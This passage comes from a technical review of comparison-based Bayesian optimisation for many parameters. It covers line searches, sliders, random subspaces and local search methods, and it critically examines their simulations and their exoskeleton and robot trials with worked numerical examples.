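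In principle the change is simple, because it affects only the prior. But Hvarfner and colleagues rescale the ratings to have variance 1 and fix the prior variance of the utilities at 1 to match. Comparisons provide no ratings to rescale, so the experimenter has to choose or learn how large the utilities are relative to the noise.

Long lengthscales also imply that changing one parameter has little effect. With prior variance 1, σ² = 0.5 and the scaled lengthscale for six parameters, a user who compares two gaits that differ only in one parameter, set to opposite ends of its range, picks the better one 79% of the time on average. With 100 parameters, this falls to 64%. Questions that change many parameters at once would be easier to answer.

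### Can comparisons determine many lengthscales?

Sparse priors and separate lengthscales are useful only if the answers can show which parameters matter. A single comparison contains no information about the kernel, and n comparisons contain at most n bits in total, including any information about the utilities.

Suppose an experimenter tests whether pelvis roll matters by asking the user to compare two gaits that differ only in roll, three times. If roll has no effect, all three answers agree 25% of the time. If roll matters so much that the two gaits' utilities are unrelated, with variance 1 and σ² = 0.5, all three answers agree 60% of the time. When roll does matter, it takes about 11 such sets on average, or 33 comparisons, to raise the odds that it matters from even to 20 to 1, provided the sets come from unrelated parts of the space. A 30-walk session gives at most 29 comparisons.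 A GP can do better when the effect follows a simple pattern, for example if the user prefers less roll almost everywhere, but it would have to find such patterns for every parameter.

Chu and Ghahramani's tests on five datasets are consistent with this. Separate lengthscales clearly helped on only one dataset, which had 54 comparisons per lengthscale, and made predictions worse on the two with only four or five. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably need to give more answers.

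Additive models face a similar problem if the groups are unknown. There are about 655 million ways to divide 20 parameters into ten pairs, and identifying the right one takes at least 29 bits of information if all of them are equally likely at the start.

*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) reports an extreme case with a neural network instead of a GP. After 100 error-free comparisons about a function of one variable, the distribution of the network's weights had barely changed from the prior. After 2,000, it had clearly changed. The paper attributes the slow change partly to the arbitrary scale of utilities, which makes the weights depend on each other, although the prior treats them as independent. Different weights can also produce the same function, so the result is a warning about models with many parameters but doesn't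 directly measure how slowly a GP would learn its lengthscales from comparisons.

An optimiser may work well without identifying the important parameters. On a problem with 388 parameters, three of which were especially important, the scaled GP of Hvarfner and colleagues didn't consistently identify those three, but it found better solutions than all the competing methods. For a short session of comparisons, one shared lengthscale or a strong prior therefore seems safer than fitting a separate lengthscale for each parameter.

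### What each method needs

The claim by Li and colleagues fairly described the methods available in 2020, but most of the ideas behind those methods don't depend on ratings. Both of their examples need only a new likelihood to learn from comparisons. The changes listed in the table always include a rule for choosing pairs, since rules for ratings score one option at a time.

| Method | Step that uses the ratings | What has to change for comparisons |
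|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings (REMBO) | Posterior and expected improvement | Likelihood |
| One-dimensional subspaces (LineBO) | Posterior and choice of a point on the line | Likelihood |
| Additive kernels | Posterior and a confidence bound for each group | Likelihood |
| Sparse prior (SAASBO) | Exact probability of the data for each set of lengthscales | Likelihood, with slower fitting |
| Dimension-scaled lengthscales | Posterior and rescaling of the ratings | Likelihood, with the size of the utilities chosen or learned |
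| Trust regions (TuRBO) | Check for a new best value | Likelihood and success test |
| Gradient estimation (GIBO) | Gradient uncertainty calculated before the trial | Central calculation fails and needs an average over both answers |
| Automatic choice of subspace size (Qian and colleagues) | Relative sizes of past improvements | Central calculation fails unless a model can estimate the improvements |

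## Searching along lines and in subspaces

A search over many parameters becomes manageable if the program considers only a small part of the options at a time, such as the gaits on a single line. Several comparison-based methods do this, some by drawing a new line for every question and others by keeping the same subspace throughout. When all the parameters matter, methods that keep the same subspace may never find the best option, because it may lie outside that subspace.

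### LineCoSpar

Tucker and colleagues combined two earlier methods in LineCoSpar. They took the idea of searching along lines from LineBO, the rating-based method of *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019). They took the kinds of feedback, comparisons and user-suggested improvements, from their own CoSpar. CoSpar worked on a full grid of gaits, so its computing time grew exponentially with the number of parameters. It worked for one or two parameters, but with four the user had to wait inconveniently long between gaits, and with five or more it was impractical.

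LineCoSpar starts at a random gait and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait that currently has the highest posterior mean, and pick evenly spaced gaits along it.
2. Compute the posterior for these gaits and for all gaits that already appear in the data, using a logistic likelihood and the Laplace approximation.
3. Draw one set of utilities from this posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and let the user walk with the gait whose drawn utility is highest.
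4. Ask the user to compare this gait with the previous one.
5. Ask whether a change would improve the gait. If the user suggests one, record that the changed gait beats the current one.
6. Take the gait with the highest posterior mean from step 2 as the centre of the next line.

Because step 2 includes the earlier gaits, the program can return to a previously preferred gait when the new line contains nothing better. With 10 gaits per line, the posterior for the 30th trial covers at most 68 gaits, regardless of the number of parameters.

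The line limits only which gaits the program can choose next. The kernel still covers all six parameters, so an answer about one line can affect predictions on later ones. In practice the effect was small, because Tucker and colleagues fixed the lengthscale at 0.15. With that lengthscale, on a test function whose six parameters each run from 0 to 1, two random options a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model therefore learns little about gaits that aren't close to ones the user has tried.

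### Improvements that the user suggests

Researchers call the suggestions in step 5 coactive feedback. The user names a parameter, a direction and a size, for example "slightly longer steps". With six parameters and two directions, a suggestion can carry up to 3.6 bits even without the size, while a comparison carries at most one bit.

LineCoSpar records that the user prefers the longer step to the current one, but not that they chose this change over eleven others. It also gives the suggestion the same noise level as a comparison between two gaits that the user has walked with. Suppose the suggested gait is 0.4 lengthscales from the current one, the prior variance is 1 and σ² is 0.5. The recorded win then gives the suggested gait an estimated lead of only 0.11, compared with 0.92 after a win between two unrelated gaits. The model treats a comparison between two such similar gaits as nearly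 a guess. A person who volunteers a change is probably more certain than that, although they haven't tried it yet.

In later work, suggestions also influence the choice of questions. In *Coactive Preference-Guided Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Shao, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) let users choose between outcomes and propose alternatives, and adapted the knowledge gradient to this mix of feedback. They applied the method to a controller for personalised plasma medicine.

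### LineCoSpar in simulation

Tucker and colleagues first tested LineCoSpar on the Hartmann functions, two standard test problems with three and six parameters, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With three parameters and error-free answers, LineCoSpar reached good options faster than CoSpar. Part of this gain may come from the likelihood, since CoSpar used the probit curve and LineCoSpar used the logistic one. CoSpar could not run with six parameters, so they tested LineCoSpar alone.

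They also added errors to the simulated user's answers on the six-parameter function. Performance held up until the user picked the worse of two options 27% of the time when their values differed by 0.5. The function's values range from 0 to about 3.3, so a user with this error rate is fairly unreliable.

The simulations used 100 random functions of six parameters to estimate how many gaits a person would have to try. When the simulated user suggested improvements, LineCoSpar reached high values after about 20 trials. But the formula for these "polynomials" simplifies to a constant times a weighted sum of the parameters. The utility therefore changes in only one direction, and a change that improves one gait improves every other gait too. The simulated suggestions were also always correct. A real user's comfort probably has a peak inside the parameter range, so 20 trials is an optimistic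 estimate.

### Six people and six gait parameters

The six volunteers in the human trial had never worn an exoskeleton. Step length could vary from 8 to 18 cm, step duration from 0.85 to 1.15 seconds, step width from 25 to 30 cm and maximum step height from 6.5 to 7.5 cm. The pelvis could roll by 5.5 to 9.5 degrees and pitch by 10.5 to 14.5 degrees. Each person tried 30 gaits in about an hour. They then compared the gait the model predicted to be best with four random ones, without being told that the search was over.

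| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for the chosen gait | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 20 of 24 |

The 24 comparisons are not independent, because each person's four all involve the same chosen gait. A random gait that happened to be good would also win all four. If a user makes no errors, a random gait compared with four other random gaits is equally likely to win 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times. Six such gaits, one per person, would together win 20 or more of the 24 comparisons about 1.3% of the time. The chosen gaits were therefore very probably better than random ones.

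It is harder to say how much better the chosen gaits were than random ones. They won 5/6 of their comparisons, the rate expected for the best of five random gaits. If users gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chosen gaits would have been about as good as the best of eleven. Someone who tried 30 random gaits, always kept the winner and never erred would end with a gait that wins 97% of such comparisons, or about 23 of 24. Real users make errors and would do somewhat worse. The trial didn't include this kind of random search for comparison, so it doesn't show that the GP or the lines helped.

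Person 4 preferred three of the four random gaits to the chosen one. If every chosen gait won each comparison with probability 5/6, at least one of six people would have a result this bad about 9% of the time. Person 4's result could be bad luck, or the search may have failed for this person. More validation comparisons would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Tucker and colleagues also report that users walked more often in regions where the model's final utilities were high (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). Thompson sampling is designed to revisit such regions, so this shows that the program ran as intended but isn't evidence that the utilities were right. The predicted best step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, nearly the whole permitted range. This may reflect real differences between users, but nobody repeated the search, so some of the spread could be error.

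### Letting the person search the line

LineCoSpar collects one comparison and then discards the line. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) instead uses projective preferential queries, in which the program fixes a starting option and a direction, and the person moves along that line until they find the best point. In the simplest case only one parameter changes, for example when a chemist rotates a molecule on a screen until its orientation looks right.

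The chosen point beats every other point on the line, so one answer stands for infinitely many comparisons. Multiplying infinitely many probabilities would give zero, so Mikkola and colleagues gave each comparison a vanishingly small weight. If the length of the line is scaled to 1, the likelihood of choosing the point c becomes

exp( −∫ Φ( (f(z) − f(c)) / (√2 σ) ) dz )

where z runs along the line. The integral is the average probability that the person would prefer another point to the chosen one. If c is far better than every other point, the likelihood is close to 1. If all points are equally good it is 0.61, and if c is far worse than nearly every other point it is 0.37.

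One answer can change the odds between two possible utility functions by a factor of at most 2.7, less than a single surprising comparison can. Under the formula, the answer is only weak evidence of how much the person prefers the chosen point. The point's location is informative because the person searched the whole line for a maximum.

The program approximates the integral with sampled points on the line and fits the posterior with the Laplace approximation. Mikkola and colleagues tested several rules for choosing the next line. Their version of expected improvement picks the line whose best point is expected to exceed the highest posterior mean by the largest margin. Another rule, preferential coordinate descent, changes one parameter at a time in a fixed order while holding the others at their current best estimates.

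They tested the rules on four standard functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 parameters. Each run had 100 questions, including one initial question per parameter, and each rule had 25 random starts. Coordinate descent did best on the first three functions, and expected improvement did best on the one with 20 parameters. Every rule, including random lines, clearly beat the pair model of González and colleagues. On the two-parameter function, that model had reached only 0.11 after 2,000 random comparisons, far from the minimum of −1.03. Random lines reached a similar value within the first few questions.

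These results favour projective queries for several reasons besides the information each query provides. The pair model is a weak competitor because it doubles the number of inputs, to 40 on the largest problem. Counting questions also leaves out the effort of searching a line. The 10-parameter Levy and 20-parameter Ackley functions are unusually easy for this kind of question, because the best setting of each parameter doesn't depend on the others. Someone who answers exactly could find the optimum by setting each parameter once. The six-parameter Hartmann function doesn't have this property, so results on it are better evidence that the method can handle parameters that interact.

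### A molecule on a copper surface

Mikkola and colleagues then asked people to place a camphor molecule on a copper surface by choosing three angles and three distances. Each session had 24 questions, each varying one of these six values. The participants were two materials scientists, a non-expert and a bot that answered at random. Afterwards, a quantum-mechanical simulation calculated the energy of the predicted best arrangement and let the molecule settle into the nearest stable position. Lower energies mean stronger binding.

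| Participant | Sessions | Energy as placed (eV) | Energy after settling (eV) | Simulation steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | −0.61 to −0.37 | −1.03 to −1.01 | 37 to 62 |
| Non-expert | 2 | −0.51 to −0.48 | −0.77 to −0.76 | 32 to 56 |
| Random bot | 4 | −0.61 to 2.23 | −0.96 to −0.64 | 63 to 127 |

All the experts' arrangements settled into lower energies than anyone else's. Before settling, however, they were no better than the non-expert's or the bot's best. This was mainly because people put the molecule too high above the surface; height was apparently the hardest variable to judge by eye.

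Both experts already knew the optimal arrangement, so the experiment shows that 24 answers can transfer an expert's knowledge into a model, but not that an expert could use the method to find an unknown optimum. Mikkola and colleagues say that ten sessions are too few to validate the result.

### Sliders and galleries

Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017) had earlier used the same kind of question for design in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*. They gave people a single slider that changed several settings of a photograph at once, such as brightness, contrast and colour balance. One end was the best design so far, and the other was the design with the highest expected improvement anywhere in the space. The program could make the slider 25% longer, in case people disliked choosing its ends.

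Their likelihood treats the answer as a choice between only three designs, the chosen one and the two ends:

P(choice) = e^{f(chosen)/s} / ( e^{f(chosen)/s} + e^{f(end 1)/s} + e^{f(end 2)/s} )

Koyama and colleagues tried adding more points from the slider but saw no significant improvement, probably because the kernel is smooth. If a middle point beats both ends, the model already predicts a peak near it.

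In simulations with 2, 6 and 20 parameters, searching with a slider came closer to the optimum than choosing between two or four designs. Some of this advantage doesn't come from learning, because the simulated utility peaked exactly in the centre of the range and sliders tend to pass near the centre. With 20 parameters, the best point on a slider between two random designs is typically about 0.9 from the centre, while the better of two random designs is about 1.2 away.

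A test with crowd workers avoids this objection. The workers adjusted six settings to match a photograph to a reference image, and the slider again gave smaller errors than choosing between two or four images, although each method had only three runs. A slider task took less than twice as long as a comparison, but the search converged more than twice as fast. In their main application, Koyama and colleagues collected at least five answers for each slider and used the median position. Each photograph took fifteen sliders and cost $5.25.

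*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) replaces the line with a plane. People see a grid of images from a two-dimensional part of the space and pick the best. This took far fewer rounds than the slider, and one example shows a photograph adjusted with 12 colour settings after four rounds. But people have to look through more images in each round, so fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less work.

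Koide and Okoso published another slider method in 2024. According to Menn and colleagues, it uses the EUBO rule to balance refining good designs with exploring elsewhere. They add that it has no public implementation and that the slider may not suit other applications.

A computer can redraw a photograph instantly as the user moves a slider, but an exoskeleton user would have to take a walk to try each position, so one slider answer could require as many walks as several pairwise comparisons. A slider might still work for parameters that the device can safely change while the user is walking.

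### Preference embedding

*High-Dimensional Dueling Optimization with Preference Embedding* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) presents PE-DBO, which searches one random subspace throughout, as REMBO does with ratings. For each question, PE-DBO chooses two points y and y′ in the d-dimensional subspace and shows the person the options Ay and Ay′, where A is the fixed random matrix.

PE-DBO fits the pair model of González and colleagues to the answers, and this model takes 2d inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the doubling to comparisons, but a GP with one utility per option would need only d inputs.

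The method assumes that nearly every comparison depends on only a few directions. Formally, there must be a low-dimensional subspace such that projecting both options onto it changes the probability of the answer by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds if the utility has a low effective dimension, even if the remaining directions have small effects.

The first theorem applies to unbounded parameters. If d is large enough, then with probability 1, every pair of options has a counterpart pair in the random subspace, and the first option's probability of winning differs by at most 2ε between the two pairs. The subspace therefore contains an option that does nearly as well against any rival as the true best one. The theorem doesn't cover how many comparisons the program needs to find that option.

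A second theorem, for parameters with limits, gives a sufficient size for the region that the program searches. In the main simulations, ten parameters mattered and d was 12. For ε = 0.1, the theorem gives a radius of about 490, but the box that Zhang and colleagues searched reached only 4.9 from its centre. The guarantee doesn't cover a box this small, though they argue that it is enough when the optimum isn't near the edge of the range.

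The simulations used four functions with 200 parameters, of which ten had a large effect. After 30 initial comparisons and 50 chosen ones, PE-DBO had found better options than three competitors on every function. On two of the functions, increasing the number of parameters from 50 to 500 barely changed PE-DBO's performance. Zhang and colleagues built these functions to satisfy the assumption, so the results show how the method performs when the assumption is true.

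### Molecules and web pages

Two tests used real data, with trained models in place of human judges. A neural network compared web pages described by 136 features, and a random forest compared molecules described by 31. PE-DBO found the best options in both tests after 80 chosen comparisons per run.

To check the assumption, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the judge's score varied within smaller subspaces. On the web pages, a 50-dimensional subspace covered the full range of scores, and 25 dimensions were enough for the molecules. A subspace that covers the full range contains a very good option, which is what an optimiser needs, but the remaining directions may still matter a lot to people's answers. For example, cos(10a) · cos(10b) takes all its values along the line b = 0, yet it also varies with b.

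Most highly relevant web pages had extreme feature values, so the best options lay near the edge of the range. The small box that had worked in the simulations performed badly on the web pages, and the researchers had to enlarge it. This is a practical weakness, because an experimenter with a new user wouldn't know in advance which box to choose.

In another experiment with the web pages, rating-based methods had the same total budget as comparison-based ones, and each rating counted as two comparisons. The rating-based methods led at first, but PE-DBO finished ahead of random embedding with ratings. The judge was a neural network, so the two-to-one ratio was an assumption.

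### When every parameter matters

Preference embedding assumes that preferences lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Menn and colleagues write that LineCoSpar and projective queries assume this too, but a simple case shows that they do not.

Suppose a user's discomfort with a gait is its squared distance from their ideal gait, with all six parameters equally important, scaled so that the starting gait has a discomfort of 1. The next table gives the average discomfort remaining if the user always finds the exact best point on each line, ignoring the limits on the parameters. The fixed plane is a random two-dimensional subspace through the starting gait.

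| Lines searched | New random line each time | One parameter at a time | Lines within one fixed plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | at least 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0 | at least 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0 | at least 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0 | at least 0.67 |

On average, a random plane allows only two sixths of the possible improvement, and further answers cannot recover the rest. In general, a fixed subspace of d dimensions allows a share equal to d divided by the number of parameters. This share would be 37% for the web pages and 81% for the molecules, so preference embedding could have done well on the molecules even if every feature had mattered equally.

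With six parameters, each new random line removes one sixth of the remaining discomfort on average, wherever the ideal gait lies. The search slows down as parameters are added, but it doesn't get stuck. Reducing the discomfort by 90% takes about 13 lines with six parameters, 45 with 20 and 230 with 100. If only six of the 100 matter, it takes about 13 again, because the position along the other 94 has no effect. Searching along random lines is therefore faster when the effective dimension is low, but doesn't require it. LineCoSpar would need many more lines, since it uses only one comparison per line.

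Changing one parameter at a time works best in this example because the parameters don't interact. It can be slow when two parameters have to change together. Let x and y be step length and step duration on suitable scales, and let the discomfort be 25(x − y)² + (x + y − 2)², which is lowest at x = y = 1. A user who starts from x = y = 0 and alternates between the parameters, setting each to its best value given the other, closes about 8% of the remaining gap with each adjustment and needs about 30 adjustments to close 90% of it. A single slider that raises both parameters equally would lead straight to the ideal gait.

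Random lines have a different weakness when the utility has several peaks. Suppose the best gaits form a ball whose radius is 0.3 times its distance from the current favourite. With two parameters, a random line through the favourite crosses the ball 19% of the time. With six, only about one line in 1,200 does, so the search is effectively local even though each line runs across the whole range.

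*BOIDS* (2024), which presents a rating-based successor to LineBO, reports that LineBO can't compete with recent high-dimensional methods in practice. It suggests two likely causes, the random directions and the small number of options on a line, and learns its directions from the data instead. The slider of Koyama and colleagues and the expected improvement rule of Mikkola and colleagues also use the model to choose the line, so they can aim it at a distant region that looks promising. But finding that region requires searching all the parameters at once, which random lines were meant to avoid.

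## Searching near the current best option

A search can also keep every parameter but try only options close to one the user already likes. The rating-based methods TuRBO and GIBO work this way, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn et al., 2026) adapts their ideas to comparisons. Its TuRPBO method searches a box around the current winner. GIPBO estimates the direction in which the utility rises fastest, and PrefSQP also estimates how it curves.

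Nearby options are useful because the kernel correlates them even when there are so many parameters that two random options are practically unrelated. The drawback is that a local search may stop at a local maximum and never find a higher one elsewhere.

### TuRPBO: a box around the winner

Of these methods, TuRPBO stays closest to the rating-based method it adapts. It starts with a box that spans 80% of each parameter's range and is centred on the current winner. Thompson sampling picks a new option inside the box, and the trial counts as a success if the user prefers this option to the winner.

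The box doubles in width when the number of successes in a row equals the number of parameters. It halves after the same number of failures in a row, or after four if there are fewer than four parameters. Once the box is narrower than about 0.8% of the range, the search restarts around a new option.

When answers are noisy, the box shrinks slowly because one lucky win resets the count of failures. Suppose every new option is worse than the winner but still wins 10% of the time. The box then takes about 9 comparisons to halve for the first time with six parameters, but about 280 with 32 parameters, which is nearly the whole budget in the tests described below. TuRPBO can therefore search widely for a long time. Brunzema and Trimpe's *BayeSQP* similarly calls TuRBO "pseudo-local" because it can explore several areas before it settles on one.

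### GIPBO: estimating the gradient

GIPBO starts at the winner of a first comparison and repeats these steps:

1. Generate candidates on four spheres around the current option, with radii from 0.05 to 0.2 when each parameter runs from 0 to 1.
2. Score each candidate by how much an answer about it should reduce the uncertainty about the gradient, and let the user try the one with the highest score.
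3. Ask the user to compare it with the winner of the current round, then refit the model.
4. After as many questions as there are parameters, move from the current option along the estimated gradient and begin a new round there.

The score of candidate x in step 2 is

V − P(x wins) · V₊(x) − P(x loses) · V₋(x)

where V is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, and V₊ and V₋ are the values it would have after a win or a loss. Each score therefore requires two fits of the model. GIPBO generates 50 candidates per parameter, up to a maximum of 512, so choosing a single question can take 1,024 fits.

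The score is approximate because it assumes that the user will compare each candidate with the option at the centre of the spheres. Once a candidate has won, the user compares later ones with that winner instead.

Because the full method takes a lot of computation, Menn and colleagues also tested GIPBOr, which picks random options from the same region and keeps the gradient step. The full method did better with 8 and 16 parameters, but its advantage largely disappeared with 32 because 512 candidates were too few to find a question close to the best one.

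Ten comparisons per parameter allow only ten moves. Each move covers about half a lengthscale, so with a lengthscale of 0.1 the ten moves cover at most 0.5, while two random options in a 32-parameter space are typically 2.3 apart. The user also doesn't compare the new position with the old one before the next round begins, so a move in the wrong direction can go unnoticed.

### PrefSQP: adding curvature

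The gradient can point in a poor direction when parameters interact. In the earlier example, a user's discomfort is 25(x − y)² + (x + y − 2)², where x and y are the scaled step length and step duration. The best gait is at x = y = 1. From x = 1 and y = 0, only y has to change, but a gradient step points 43 degrees away from the best gait because it lowers x almost as much as it raises y.

Newton's method corrects this by using the curvature. If g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, the step is

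p = −H⁻¹ g

In the example, this leads straight to the best gait.

PrefSQP adapts BayeSQP, which Brunzema and Trimpe designed for ratings and for problems with constraints. In each round, PrefSQP draws as many random options as there are parameters from a ball of radius 0.05 around the current option. The user compares each with the current option, and PrefSQP refits the pairwise GP. It then reads g and H from the model and, if necessary, changes H so that the step leads towards a maximum rather than a minimum. Finally, Thompson sampling chooses among 100 step lengths between zero and the full Newton step.

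BayeSQP can also account for the uncertainty of its estimates when it chooses a direction. Menn and colleagues left this out because they considered the variances from the Laplace approximation too inaccurate. When they tested both versions with 32 parameters, the results were similar.

With 32 parameters, H contains 528 different numbers, but each round provides only 32 yes-or-no answers. Much of the estimated curvature must therefore come from the kernel and from earlier rounds.

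### How errors reach the gradient and curvature

The GP calculates derivatives from the estimated utilities of the options that the user has tried. The Laplace approximation uses the peak of the posterior, f̂, for these utilities, although the exact calculation would use the posterior mean, f̄. Everything else in the formulas is the same, so Menn and colleagues could express the errors exactly:

error in the gradient = ∇k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f̄ − f̂)

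error in the curvature = ∇²k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f̄ − f̂)

Here ∇ and ∇² are the first and second derivatives with respect to x. An error in the utilities affects both formulas, but second derivatives can magnify it more. For example, without a GP, we could estimate the slope from two points 0.05 apart by dividing the difference between their utilities by 0.05. For the curvature, we would take three points with the same spacing and divide the second difference of their utilities by 0.05². An error of 0.01 in one of the outer utilities would then change the slope by 0.2 and the curvature by 4.

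The actual errors may be much smaller, because the kernel tends to give neighbouring options similar errors, which largely cancel in such differences. If the peak understates all utilities by the same proportion, that also does no harm, because GIPBO sets its step length separately and a common factor cancels in H⁻¹g. For the same reason, neither method needs the scale of the utilities, which comparisons do not determine.

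Uneven errors worsen the search direction. The formulas don't show how often this happens, because f̄ requires the exact posterior that the Laplace approximation was meant to avoid. Menn and colleagues therefore tested whether the curvature was useful by comparing the optimisers' performance, which shows whether PrefSQP works but not how accurate its derivatives are.

### Tests on simulated functions

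In these tests, a program made each comparison instead of a person. It added noise to the values of two options and reported which was larger. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the function's approximate range. Menn and colleagues repeated each experiment 10 times and allowed about 10 new trials per parameter. They compared their methods with four global ones: evenly spread random options, qEUBO, the hallucination method with expected improvement, and GLISp, which models the utility as a sum of radial functions instead of a GP.

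The first test functions had 8 to 96 parameters and were drawn at random from a GP with a lengthscale of 0.1 or 0.5. Every run started from two random options. Local search helped most when there were many parameters and the lengthscale was 0.1. PrefSQP did particularly well in those cases, and TuRPBO was the most reliable method overall.

This setting strongly favours local search. With 96 parameters and a lengthscale of 0.1, random options are typically 40 lengthscales apart, so no model could use answers from one region to predict answers in another. It is unknown whether people's preferences ever vary this sharply.

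On the smoother functions, the local methods had less of an advantage and sometimes got stuck on poor peaks, so the global methods could beat them. TuRPBO was better at escaping a bad start because its first box is wide. PrefSQP may have struggled partly because nearby options differ little in value. If the function's values span six prior standard deviations, a simulated user who compares two options 0.05 apart gives the right answer about 67% of the time when the lengthscale is 0.1, but only 54% when it is 0.5.

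GIPBO, GIPBOr and qEUBO also got worse when they had to learn the lengthscales. GIPBO's steps depend directly on these lengthscales, so a bad estimate makes them too long or too short.

Results were similar on four standard functions with 6, 16, 32 and 64 parameters. The local methods' advantage grew with the number of parameters. PrefSQP consistently beat GIPBO, which suggests that even approximate curvature helps. It also beat TuRPBO on the 64-parameter function, but TuRPBO did best on the six-parameter Hartmann function, which is fairly smooth.

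The methods differ greatly in computing time. The table gives each method's average for the 32-parameter Levy function on eight processor cores, with about 320 questions per run.

| Method | Seconds per run | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Random options | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| GIPBOr | 12 | 0.04 |
| GLISp | 20 | 0.06 |
| TuRPBO | 520 | 1.6 |
| PrefSQP | 553 | 1.7 |
| qEUBO | 707 | 2.2 |
| Hallucination method | 7,550 | 24 |
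| GIPBO | 15,556 | 49 |

A user could easily wait two seconds for TuRPBO or PrefSQP. GIPBO takes more than four hours of computing per run, and Menn and colleagues didn't test it or the hallucination method with more than 33 parameters.

### Walking policies: the final result and the way there

In the last tests, the program tuned controllers for two simulated robots. The controller for the one-legged Hopper had 33 parameters, and the one for the two-legged Walker2D had 102. Each trial was one attempt at walking. Before searching, the program tried five random controllers per parameter and started from the best one, to imitate an engineer who already has a crude controller.

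The table gives the average score of the best controller found and the sum of the scores of all trials. The sum matters when poor trials are unpleasant or damage equipment.

| Method | Hopper, best | Hopper, sum | Walker2D, best | Walker2D, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random options | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |
| GLISp | 630 | 17,457 | 112 | −5,921 |
| qEUBO | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| Hallucination method | 372 | 70,445 | – | – |
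| PrefSQP | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| GIPBOr | 453 | 82,143 | 267 | 40,389 |
| GIPBO | 489 | 90,767 | – | – |
| TuRPBO | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |

TuRPBO found the best controller for both robots. On Hopper, its final score was only 1.2 times qEUBO's, a gap that could easily be due to chance given ten runs with such variable results. Its summed score was 12.5 times qEUBO's, so the clear benefit of staying near a good controller on this problem was fewer bad trials, not a much better final controller. On Walker2D, TuRPBO was clearly ahead of qEUBO on both measures.

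The other local methods had far higher sums than qEUBO and GLISp on Hopper but ended below them. The hallucination method also had a high sum even though it is global, so avoiding bad trials doesn't require an explicitly local method. PrefSQP's advantage over gradient steps didn't carry over to these problems either, since GIPBOr, which chooses its questions at random, scored slightly higher than PrefSQP on both robots.

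The good start was important. When Menn and colleagues began with two random controllers instead, the gradient-based methods found worse controllers than random search did. Even TuRPBO's final result on Hopper was no better than random search's. They suggest that future methods search globally first, then refine locally.

The tests may also favour local search because the cap of 0.5 on the lengthscales applied to qEUBO too.

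### How many questions people can answer

Ten comparisons per parameter amount to 330 for Hopper and 1,020 for Walker2D, after the 165 and 510 initial random trials. If each comparison took 45 seconds of walking, as in the hip exoskeleton study by Ramella and colleagues, 330 comparisons would take about four hours and 1,020 would take nearly thirteen.

Studies with people use much smaller budgets. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, stopped each task after 20 rounds to limit demands on participants' time. In each task, participants adjusted five colour settings of a photograph or four settings of a text summariser. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), Menn and colleagues had people tune robots with two to four parameters in 15 to 20 trials. The table compares some of these budgets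 with the simulations.

| Task | Parameters | Comparisons | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone backflips (Menn and colleagues) | 2 | up to 14 | 7 |
| Food extruder (Erarslan and colleagues) | 3 | 29 | 10 |
| Photographs (Ou and colleagues) | 5 | up to 20 | 4 |
| Atalante gaits (Tucker and colleagues) | 6 | up to 29 | 5 |
| Simulated Hopper | 33 | 330 | 10 |
| Simulated Walker2D | 102 | 1,020 | 10 |

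People can manage ten comparisons per parameter when there are three parameters (30 comparisons), but probably not when there are 33 (330 comparisons). In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to compare videos of an assistive robot. Participants completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit and became severely tired. People without such impairments may last longer, although walking in an exoskeleton is more strenuous than watching videos.

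Local search also requires people to judge small differences. In the Atalante trial, step length could vary by 10 cm, so PrefSQP's radius of 0.05 would correspond to a change of at most 5 mm, which few users would notice. GIPBO excludes options closer than 0.05 for this reason, but the minimum distance may need to be larger for a person.

With TuRPBO, the user may also have to compare a new gait with one they last tried twenty walks ago. In the crash-feedback study, the person tuning a small balancing robot could repeat the best setting when it was hard to recall, and only 15 of the 20 runs led to a decision. Comparing with the best option still seems worthwhile. In that study's simulations, it gave an average normalised score of 0.85, against 0.83 for comparing with the last option or comparing two new ones, with the same number of trials.

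The study also reduces bad trials by letting users report a trial as a "crash", which the program then records as a loss to every successful trial. In simulations, this cut the share of crashes from 30% to 11% when new options were compared with the best one. Crash reports could be combined with a local search, since they change only the data.

### A related trial with exoskeleton users

No published study appears to have tested TuRPBO, GIPBO or PrefSQP with people. The closest is a later trial by another group, in which Liu, Li and colleagues adjusted six parameters of a hip exoskeleton for five healthy users (*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, 2026). The parameters set the timing and strength of the assistance at three points in each stride.

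The method draws most of its candidates from a Gaussian distribution centred on settings with high estimated utility, and the rest from the whole range. Each setting's weight in the Gaussian is proportional to the exponential of its estimated utility, so a setting with a utility of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of one with a utility of 0. The search is therefore only loosely local, and it doesn't use a shrinking box. The method then chooses two of the candidates by upper confidence bound, with a smaller uncertainty bonus for the second.

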